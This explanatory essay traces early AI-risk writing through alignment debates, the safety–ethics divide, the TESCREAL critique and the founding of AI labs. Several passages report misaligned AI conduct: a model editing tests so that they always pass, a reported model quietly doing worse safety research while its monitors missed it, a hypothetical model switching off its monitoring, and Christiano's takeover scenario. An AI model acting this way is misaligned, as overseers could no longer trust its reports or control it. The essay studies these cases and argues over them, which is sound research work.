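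Advances in AI have spread quickly. Several companies have models of similar ability, and anyone can download others that are only some months behind. Researchers change employers, and rivals buy the same chips and read many of the same papers. So far, the evidence favors Robin Hanson's view that advances would spread among competitors rather than leave one project far ahead.

We still don't know what would happen if progress became much faster. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that people would get plenty of warning, thinks this could happen soon. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the system halfway through an intelligence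 explosion, and the labs would be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He was right in 2018 that AI would become a huge industry before anyone built a superintelligence, but that warning has not made him less worried.

### Machines that pursue the wrong goals

The most important prediction in these texts was that intelligent machines would pursue goals their makers never intended. In 2023 Legg told TIME that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as making sure AI systems understand human values. He thought many pessimists had failed to change their views in response, and he gave a 70% chance that he and others would solve the alignment problem by 2028.

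Bostrom's worry that human values would be hard to program doesn't apply in the same way to language models. A model asked how to get rid of a headache won't suggest removing the head, because it has learned from millions of pages what people want when they complain of headaches.

Yudkowsky had argued by 2008 that a machine could understand human morality well and still not act on it. Progress on understanding makes it easier to tell a system what people want, but developers still have to make sure the system acts on it.

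Christiano thinks they are a long way from managing this. On 9 November 2026 he opened a series of three lectures in Toronto with what he called "the most important sentence", that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), a takeover means that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a takeover would require the kind of superintelligence he described to Patel, the two numbers imply that he thinks such a system would take over within the year about 30% of the time.

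His main reason is the way companies train their models. As the journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports, he worries that training rewards high scores when it should reward helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Suppose a company trains a model to fix software and rewards it whenever the program passes a set of tests:

1. The model can repair the program, or it can change the tests so that they always pass.
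2. Both earn the same score, and changing the tests is often easier, so training makes it more common.
3. The company notices and writes a better grader that checks the tests for tampering.
4. Training now favors any form of cheating that the new grader misses.

In this example, the instructions are fine but the grading is imperfect, whereas the factory owner in Bostrom's paperclip story gives the machine a foolish goal. Christiano told Patel that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doubts they will be enough for a superintelligence, whose work people might be unable to judge.

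An experiment at OpenAI shows that a model can depart from its makers' intentions in a way neither Legg nor Christiano described. In November 2026 the company reported that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research than on comparable tasks, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. The problem grew during training and seemed to be connected with the model's ethical doubts about the research. If so, the model understood human values well enough to have moral objections, as Legg would expect, and still hid its behavior from the people in charge. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so the result is better evidence for the general prediction than for Christiano's explanation.

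Legg and Christiano may disagree less than their tone suggests. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. If there were two approaches, each with an independent 45% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 70%,

which is Legg's figure. The weak point is independence, because methods that use similar networks and similar graders could easily fail for the same reason. Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves find the solution during the intelligence explosion, which requires trusting them with the problem before anyone has solved it.

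Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. His warning is harder to dismiss because he pioneered the training of AI on human feedback. But since at least 2013 he has worked with people who feared AI, so he wasn't neutral when he weighed the evidence.

### What the early texts left at the edge

Futurists have generally been good at predicting what would be technically feasible and poor at predicting its social consequences, according to the LessWrong post *Futurism's Track Record*. This fits the early writing on AI only in part, because some writers did foresee misuse and arms races. Vinge expected competition to defeat any ban, and Gubrud, who wrote for specialists, described governments racing to build automated armies.

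Warnings about discrimination are much harder to find in these texts, probably because the writers had in mind programs with goals that somebody wrote by hand. Such a program has no obvious way to pick up prejudice, but a system that learns from human decisions can easily copy the bias in them. The futurists could have known about the problem. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a London medical school had used a computer program that marked down women and applicants with non-European names. A doctor at the school had written it to imitate the human selectors. But the problem had little to do with machines more intelligent than people.

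The early writers discussed work mostly by imagining its end. Good wrote in 1959 that after the explosion it would "no longer be necessary for people to work". In a 1994 essay that Armstrong and Sotala cite, Hanson wrote about the mass unemployment that might follow if people could copy artificial workers cheaply. Both described a world that already had machines as capable as people, and said less about the period before that, when a translator might lose half her income to software that still makes mistakes.

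The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made one of the better early forecasts about jobs. In 1960 he predicted that machines could do any human work within twenty years, which was far too soon. But he added that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that deal with rough physical surroundings, such as some manual work and operating earth-moving equipment. This second prediction has held up well, since AI can now draft a contract but can't fix a leaking pipe.

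The early writing foresaw only part of the risk of concentrated power. Bostrom took very seriously the possibility that one project would end up ruling the world, and OpenAI's founders said they wanted to prevent it. They worried about whoever would control a superintelligence. The everyday power of a few large companies over prices, information and politics got less attention, and the Extropians' faith in markets gave them little reason to look for it. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, criticized that faith while the movement was still active, objecting to the Extropians' wish to get rid of governments and leave the world to money and technology.

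Few of the early writers considered how their warnings might affect competition. A reader told that the first superintelligence will decide everyone's future may conclude that nobody should build one, or that somebody trustworthy should build it first. Legg saw the danger in 2011, when he said that AI risk received too little attention but that more attention could be a "double edged sword". He said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He was already running a company that hoped to build AGI. After Musk helped start a rival, the race was much less secret than the one Legg had described.

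### What counts as AI safety

People still disagree about whether the neglected harms belong to the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the history of AI safety from Bostrom and Yudkowsky through "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that Dario Amodei and his colleagues wrote to make the subject respectable. Roytburg and Miller connect the problems in that paper with the older fears. For example, they link "negative side effects", the damage a system does on the way to its goal, with Bostrom's paperclips. AI ethics, by contrast, grew out of the study of fairness and of technology's place in society, and its researchers ask whose interests a system serves.

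To measure how far apart the safety and ethics groups are, Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for papers with terms typical of either field. They used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. In these, 83.1% of collaborations between co-authors stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure would have been about 51% if purely safety and purely ethics authors had chosen co-authors at random from their combined pool. The links between the groups depend on few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share rose to 90.7%.

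The divide is real but probably less complete than these figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% used terms from both lists. The lists also define safety broadly enough to include people who have never worried about superintelligence.

Critics of work on existential risk often say that it draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, which doesn't show one field crowding out the other. But paper counts are a poor measure of funding or access to politicians, which are the critics' main concerns. Some engineers, in turn, complain that calls for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model.

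Much of what researchers publish as AI safety has little to do with Bostrom. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", included work on machines that resist correction or change their own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is a natural extension of ordinary engineering. They worry that treating existential risk as its defining concern will put off researchers who don't share that concern, mislead the public, and turn skeptics against safety measures in general.

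The reviewers' method favored this result. They searched for papers with words like "robust", which engineers commonly use, and left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people who fear superintelligence publish much of their work. They acknowledge the second limitation. The review also stopped in November 2023, so it misses the field's later growth. Still, it shows that many people were making AI safer without having been recruited by futurist writing.

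In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many safety researchers would agree if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice these researchers often treat work on bias, privacy, misinformation and the private concentration of power as marginal, and reserve the name for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The boundaries of a field affect who gets grants, whose papers students read, and which experts politicians invite. Under the broader definition, someone who studies biased hiring software would have the same claim to attend a government meeting on AI safety as someone who studies deceptive models.

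They want people to judge every project on its merits, whatever kind of harm it addresses. That would remove an arbitrary barrier, but it might change funding less than they hope. A donor who accepts Bostrom's argument that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives could adopt the new definition, compare all the projects fairly, and still fund the same people as before.

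## The dispute over the field's ideology and insularity

Safety researchers who treat bias and privacy as marginal may simply be specializing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, offer a less charitable explanation. In "The TESCREAL bundle," they trace the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. The paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*.

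### The argument

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, most of which have already come up:

| Movement | Main idea | Someone associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | An optimistic, free-market version of transhumanism | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity is coming, and people should help it go well | Ray Kurzweil |
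| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can with money and careers | Will MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority | Toby Ord |

Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one bundle. Their argument, which Jaiswal (2025) summarizes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, runs roughly like this:

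1. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists in Britain and the United States tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, in some places through forced sterilization.
2. Later, genetic engineering and other technologies promised to improve people by individual choice. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics and count transhumanism as part of it.
3. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism or share its members, its donors and its hope for a utopia of enhanced or artificial minds.
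4. People from these movements founded, funded and staffed the organizations that made AGI a goal.
5. The eugenicists' prejudices survive among them. The systems they build therefore harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Somebody testing a program that reads chest X-rays knows what goes in, what should come out and what counts as a mistake. Nobody can list these for a machine that can do practically anything. The companies don't even agree on what they are building, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* illustrates by putting their definitions side by side. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, and that researchers should build systems for defined tasks.

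Some people who fear an AI catastrophe accept much of this. Navaie (2026) writes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can fully establish that a general-purpose system is safe. But he compares the problem to medicine, where trials make claims about drugs more reliable even though they can't cover every kind of patient.

### How much of the history holds up

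The claim that these movements share people is the best supported part. Bostrom alone connects several of them, since he posted on the Extropians list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and wrote the essay on the far future that early effective altruists recommended to Holden Karnofsky. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has objected that he has never met a cosmist. But Goertzel, who once employed Shane Legg and helped give AGI its name, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*.

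The descent from eugenics is harder to establish. At a live event, Gebru and Torres called the link direct (Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*). Their main evidence is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Globaia dates the transhumanist movement to the late 1980s, about thirty years after Huxley popularized the word. The Extropians' use of it doesn't show that they got their ideas from him. Huxley also co-wrote a book in 1935 attacking the race science of the time, which complicates the link.

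The evidence about Bostrom is more direct. In a 1996 email to the Extropians list, he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologized in January 2023 and called the email disgusting, but declined to give an opinion on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying it wasn't his field. His 2002 paper on existential risks also lists "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenic fear that less intelligent people will have more children. He dismissed it in part because IQ scores had been rising and he expected other developments to make it irrelevant long before it had any effect.

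The email shows that a founder of the field held a racist belief in his twenties. It doesn't show how many others on the list agreed with him, or whether the belief affected his later arguments about AI. People outside this history had also made earlier versions of those arguments. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of dominant machines to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and Alan Turing had expressed it in 1951.

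### From an ugly origin to present-day research

Even if every link in the history were sound, today's work wouldn't necessarily be tainted. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and researchers who measure racial bias in software use both. An idea's origin can still be a good reason to check it. If a field inherited its picture of intelligence from people who ranked races, someone should check whether its current definitions do the same. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, adds up rewards across simulated environments and doesn't include an IQ score.

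*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres. It traces their comparison of AGI with a religious utopia back to twentieth-century arguments among Christian theologians. This doesn't refute them either, but it shows how easy such genealogies are to produce.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) most explicitly links the field's origins to its present work, writing that its neglect of racism against Black people is "not an accident" but a feature of its intellectual roots. As evidence, Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 classified as safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none made it central.

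That number is less damning than it looks. The model put each paper into exactly one category, and the definition of ethics research included discrimination, so a paper on racial bias would usually count as ethics whatever else it covered. Race is also rare everywhere else:

- 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, or 0.37%.
- 254 of all 69,290 papers focused on race, also 0.37%.

A paper can mention race without focusing on it, so safety papers may still do worse than average. But most machine learning researchers have no connection to the seven movements, and they hardly write about race either. Silva's more informative result is that only three of the 254 papers described racial harm as a matter of safety. The two fields use different words for harm, so a government that asks only about "safety" may hear nothing about race.

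Silva also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Gebru and Torres have reason to criticize this argument, because it can be used to dismiss almost any present harm, however small the chance of extinction. But the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at universities and at Google and didn't come out of any of these movements, told *Rolling Stone* that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias. People can rank the threats this way simply because they think the danger is real.

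### One bundle or many quarrels

James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, have called the attack on TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. They were still contesting the acronym in November 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where they also discussed alternatives to "bourgeois futurism".

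Hughes is a transhumanist and founded his institute with Bostrom, so he is not neutral, but he knows these disagreements firsthand. He has long argued that governments should regulate enhancement technologies and make them available to everyone, while More, in his Extropian creed, preferred markets to central control. But it is unfair to call the critique a conspiracy theory, because Gebru and Torres rely on published books and open memberships, and their argument doesn't require anyone to plot in secret.

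The sharpest disagreement is about whether to build AGI. Sam Altman is building it, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop him. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that "doomers" and "accelerationists" share the same ideological background, and that TESCREAL is the key to understanding both.

The people grouped under the "TESCREAL" label share a vocabulary and a belief that AGI would change everything. But some of them try to build it and others campaign against it, so something other than their shared worldview must explain which side a person takes. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. Knowing that it applies to someone helps predict roughly what they will want to talk about, but not what they will do.

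Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others, which puts him well inside the network that Gebru and Torres describe. Yet in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) wants to close the "gates" to AGI and build "powerful, trustworthy AI tools" instead, which is similar to what Gebru and Torres recommend.

The race to build AGI also has a commercial explanation. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits but calls the ideology "no less integral". Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is just as critical of the companies, put more weight on business. In *The AGI Mythology*, they describe how companies such as OpenAI revived the term "AGI" in the 2010s, at first as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing.

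Critics can reject AGI as a goal on scientific grounds, without mentioning eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the goal is so vague that it is hard to say what counts as good research or who should decide what is worth building. The paper recommends more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

So the argument that the goal is vague still stands, as does the complaint that a small, closely connected group has had great influence over which dangers are taken seriously. Researchers can check the second claim without tracing ideas back to Huxley, because it is about how people work now.

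### How the community makes its knowledge

The same issue of *First Monday* carried a study of that group. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat AI safety as an epistemic culture, a sociologists' term for the habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. They traced how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and then examined four ways in which the combined community develops and spreads its ideas:

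- career advice and online forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

Forums, career advisers, essay prizes and grants can each lead people to the others. For example, a student might read a forum post predicting AGI by 2030, ask a career adviser what to do about it, win a prize for an essay on the prediction, and use the prize to get a grant. Forum members might then discuss the student's first paper. At every step, the people judging the work are likely to share the concern that prompted it, and they often have the same donors.

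Prizes can also bring in critics. In September 2022 the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI. Few funders offer outsiders that much to prove them wrong. But the foundation chose the questions and the judges, so an objection that the questions were misguided had less chance of winning. The prize ended when Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed two months later.

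Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes are easy to study because they are mostly public, but they don't show what grantmakers tell each other in private, why they turn applicants down, or how many readers visited a forum, disagreed and left. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore parallel communities in depth. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or string theory. A community can also reinforce true beliefs in the same way as false ones.

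### Friends, funders and forums

Much of what is publicly known about private ties in the field comes from Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is central to them. Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025. It and a small circle of like-minded donors also fund programs, such as MATS, that train new researchers. A young researcher can therefore get training, a salary and an audience from people who all depend on the same few donors.

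Paul Christiano's career shows how tight the network is. METR, which tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of the nonprofit he founded. In late 2025, according to Transformer, he headed safety at the US government's center for AI standards and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. He has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought colleagues handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. Still, anyone who wants an independent opinion on a lab's safety work may struggle to find an expert who has never worked with, lived with or taken money from the people involved.

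Researchers publish much of their work outside peer review, on LessWrong and on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Prospective members of the Forum have to win the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Publishing this way can make the field slow to notice what others have already done. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, keep rediscovering existing methods.

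Insiders defend these habits mainly on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs Christiano's old nonprofit, said that someone who expects AGI within two years may not want to spend that time writing papers. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT, and machine learning researchers of every kind now post their work before review.

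They also remember that academics didn't want them. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Rejection by journals and departments explains why the community built its own forums, but it is a weaker excuse for insularity now that safety is, in Saphra's words, a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

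In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual places: they were busy, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last reason suggests insularity, and only the first has much to do with speed.

Navaie looked for signs that outsiders check the field's results. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample was very small, and Navaie coded it alone. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of itself, since replications come later, but its authors could have arranged an outside audit before publishing.

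### Chimpanzees and scheming

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported that the animals were starting to talk. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences. When he reviewed his videotapes, he found Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made.

In a 2025 paper called "Lessons from a Chimp", Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared that episode with research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its makers don't want. They saw in both a reliance on striking anecdotes and a readiness to attribute human motives. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they write that concerned researchers "may be naturally prone to over-interpret" evidence in favor of rogue behavior. They add that most papers claiming to find such behavior come from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already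 expected AGI soon.

Suppose a researcher tells a model to reach its goal at any cost, gives it a chance to switch off its monitoring, and reports that it did so in 3 of 100 tries. A reader who fears scheming may see a hidden motive, but the model may only have been following the instruction or continuing what looked like a science fiction story. To find out, someone has to repeat the test without the instruction and see whether the model switches off its monitoring less often.

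This is a warning about method, not evidence that models never scheme. Summerfield and several of his co-authors worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, and they wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously. Some later work has improved on this point. In 2026, for example, OpenAI found that a model was quietly doing worse work on safety research by comparing its results with those on similar tasks. The comparison with chimpanzees is also limited, because a chimpanzee that only seems to talk does no harm, while an AI that switches off its monitoring is dangerous whatever its motives.

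Companies may be tempted to err in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

### Signs of opening

Safety research has been moving into mainstream academia. In Silva's survey, its share of the papers accepted by the ten conferences grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Based on the total number of papers each year, that works out to a rise from about 35 peer-reviewed papers to about 1,300. Many of the new authors had probably never posted on LessWrong. MATS received about twenty times as many applications in 2025 as in 2022, although it admits few applicants and the same donors fund it.

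Contact with AI ethics has grown more slowly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classified 95.4% as "disengagement". Of the rest, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to bridge the two, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack and less likely to try to bridge the fields.

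Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper could be counted as disengaged just because it never mentions the other field. Someone who measures how well speech recognition works for Scottish accents isn't refusing to engage by leaving out superintelligence. The finding that the two fields already share problems, such as opaque models and results that nobody can reproduce, is more useful, because people can work together on those problems without agreeing about extinction.

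The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds a yearly conference for both groups. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruited mainly from the conference's 2026 attendees, about whether the field should do more research with human subjects. Most thought such research valuable, and several of the technical researchers criticized their own colleagues' habit of reducing harm to a single score.

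Bo and colleagues also write that AI safety has broadened in response to critics such as Gebru, Torres and Ahmed, and now includes more work on governance and on how people and institutions use AI. The timing is consistent with this explanation, though the spread of chatbots after 2022 would also have led researchers toward these topics. Most of the people they studied had chosen to attend a conference on both safety and ethics, yet the technical researchers among them still valued studies of people less than the others did and worked across disciplines less often. The gap is probably wider among researchers who did not attend.

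## Would the labs have existed without this writing?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is part of the AI safety community, has written that alignment ideas, effective altruists and rationalists played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He meant that they had made advanced AI arrive sooner. He added that he would feel better about a world without the three labs, though he was quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) and congratulated the movements on their influence. Both men assume that the writing mattered, so their reactions are not good evidence that it did.

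A later LessWrong post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the Singularity Institute's plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI "predictably inspired" DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. In a reply, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished planning to build such a machine from telling everyone how important it would be. He doubted that the plan provoked anybody, because he guessed that Hassabis expected the institute to fail and because DeepMind took a very different technical approach. But he saw a strong initial case that the publicity brought superintelligence closer.

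Some of that publicity came from enthusiasts rather than people giving warnings. Kurzweil was one, and so was Yudkowsky in 2000, when he gave the talk that Legg remembers. The claim that warnings started the race therefore fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than DeepMind.

### What would have to be true

The strong claim is a chain with four links, and each needs something different to be true if the writing was necessary:

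1. **Text to founder.** The founder would not have tried to build AGI without the text, and no other book, teacher or friend would have supplied the idea.
2. **Founder to money.** Nobody would have paid for the lab except investors whom this writing had influenced.
3. **Money to lab.** The lab did things that other groups were not about to do anyway.
4. **Lab to rival lab.** The rival's founders would not have started without an earlier lab to fear or to leave.

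It is hard to prove that futurist writing led DeepMind's founders to start the company. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026) that a 2009 talk in which Legg described machines that people can't control "caused the foundation of DeepMind". Mallaby also told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Hassabis and Legg met at a safety lecture. But both were researchers at University College London, so they could easily have met some other way, and Hassabis had already given up making games to study the brain.

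The money is a better case for the writing having mattered. Before Thiel invested, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, whom Mallaby calls an eccentric financier. Gammon thought AGI had "a deeply religious aspect" and compared it to finding God's algorithm. People with ordinary motives seem not to have been interested in investing in 2010. But Gammon's example also suggests that an investor could have unusual motives without getting them from Kurzweil or Yudkowsky.

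The evidence is strongest that existing labs led people to found rival ones. OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about beating DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also describes conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress. But Altman told an audience of startup founders in June 2025 that he had hesitated to start OpenAI partly because DeepMind seemed "impossibly far ahead".

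A chain can be weak even when every link looks strong. Suppose there is a 60% chance that DeepMind would not have existed without the writing, a 70% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, and a 95% chance that Anthropic would not have existed without OpenAI. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.60 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 40%.

These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out some direct ways the writing could have influenced a lab. For example, Musk and Altman read Bostrom themselves, so the writing could have been necessary for OpenAI even if DeepMind would have existed without it.

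### Graphics cards, advertisers and an old ambition

The most obvious rival explanation is that the labs were founded because AI started to work. In 2012 Ilya Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a program they had built in Toronto, in a contest to recognize what was in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet used a type of neural network that dated from the 1980s, but by 2012 there were larger photo collections to train it on and computing was cheaper. The team trained it in about six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

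Companies noticed immediately, and that December Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against each other for the three men's new company, which had no products. Google won with $44 million. Google could use better image and speech recognition whether or not anyone ever built AGI. OpenAI needed the same people. In *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025), Altman recalls that everyone he asked for advice mentioned Sutskever, and that he "stalked" him at a conference until he caught him in a hallway.

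The ambition to build a general AI was also much older than the singularity books. Turing discussed educating a child machine in 1950. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". A student who learned about AI from its founders could have picked up the goal without reading any futurist.

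By the 2000s, most researchers had stopped talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," Altman said, recalling that people were afraid to talk to him. His account flatters him, but it is consistent with the embarrassment Goertzel found among researchers at his workshop in 2006.

Deep learning and corporate demand explain well why AI improved and why Google paid for it, but they don't explain as well why anyone set up a separate lab to build AGI with nothing to sell. In The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware*, Altman describes early OpenAI as about eight people in a room trying to think of research papers to write, with no product ideas and no real expectation of revenue. Futurist writing is a good candidate for what made that seem worthwhile. After 2012 it was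 no longer the only one, because anyone who had seen AlexNet could wonder how far deep learning would go.

### Who scaled up the language models?

OpenAI's later work is harder to attribute to general progress. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the effective altruist blogger henryaj argues that people who feared AI supplied two essential parts of today's chatbots.

In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published the 2017 paper that made this method work for modern neural networks. Its six authors include Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Shane Legg, all of whom were worried about advanced AI. They saw the method as a step toward alignment, but it also turned language models into products that ordinary people wanted to use.

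The other is scaling. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single language model. The journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, reports that many colleagues doubted it would work and some wanted to go more gradually. The result was GPT-3. According to henryaj, it's not obvious that anyone else was spending, or wanted to spend, millions of dollars on training language models.

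That goes a little too far, as the sizes of the models show. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network:

| Model | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Nvidia's Megatron-LM | 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| Google's T5 | 2019 | 11 billion |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion |

Before GPT-3, Nvidia and Google were already building models several times as large as GPT-2. Their models, like GPT-2 and GPT-3, used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But GPT-3 was about 16 times the size of Google's model, and GPT-2 may have encouraged both Nvidia and Google to build theirs. Without OpenAI, other companies would probably have reached the size of GPT-3 in smaller steps. Nobody knows whether that would have taken one year or five. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway.

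### Labs with other origins

If big AI labs also arose among people with no connection to this writing, then the writing wasn't necessary for big AI labs in general. Five cases are worth comparing:

| Lab | Began | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 2011 | Google's Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, with Andrew Ng of Stanford |
| Facebook's AI lab, now Meta's | 2013 | Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to run it |
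| Mistral | 2023 | Three French researchers, one from DeepMind and two from Meta |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk |

Google Brain is the most useful comparison. It began before AlexNet and before Google bought DeepMind, and Google could fund it from advertising revenue. Facebook's lab followed two years later. The two labs show that large companies would have pursued deep learning on a large scale even without DeepMind, but not that they would have aimed at AGI so early. Both began mainly as research groups that could also improve their owners' products.

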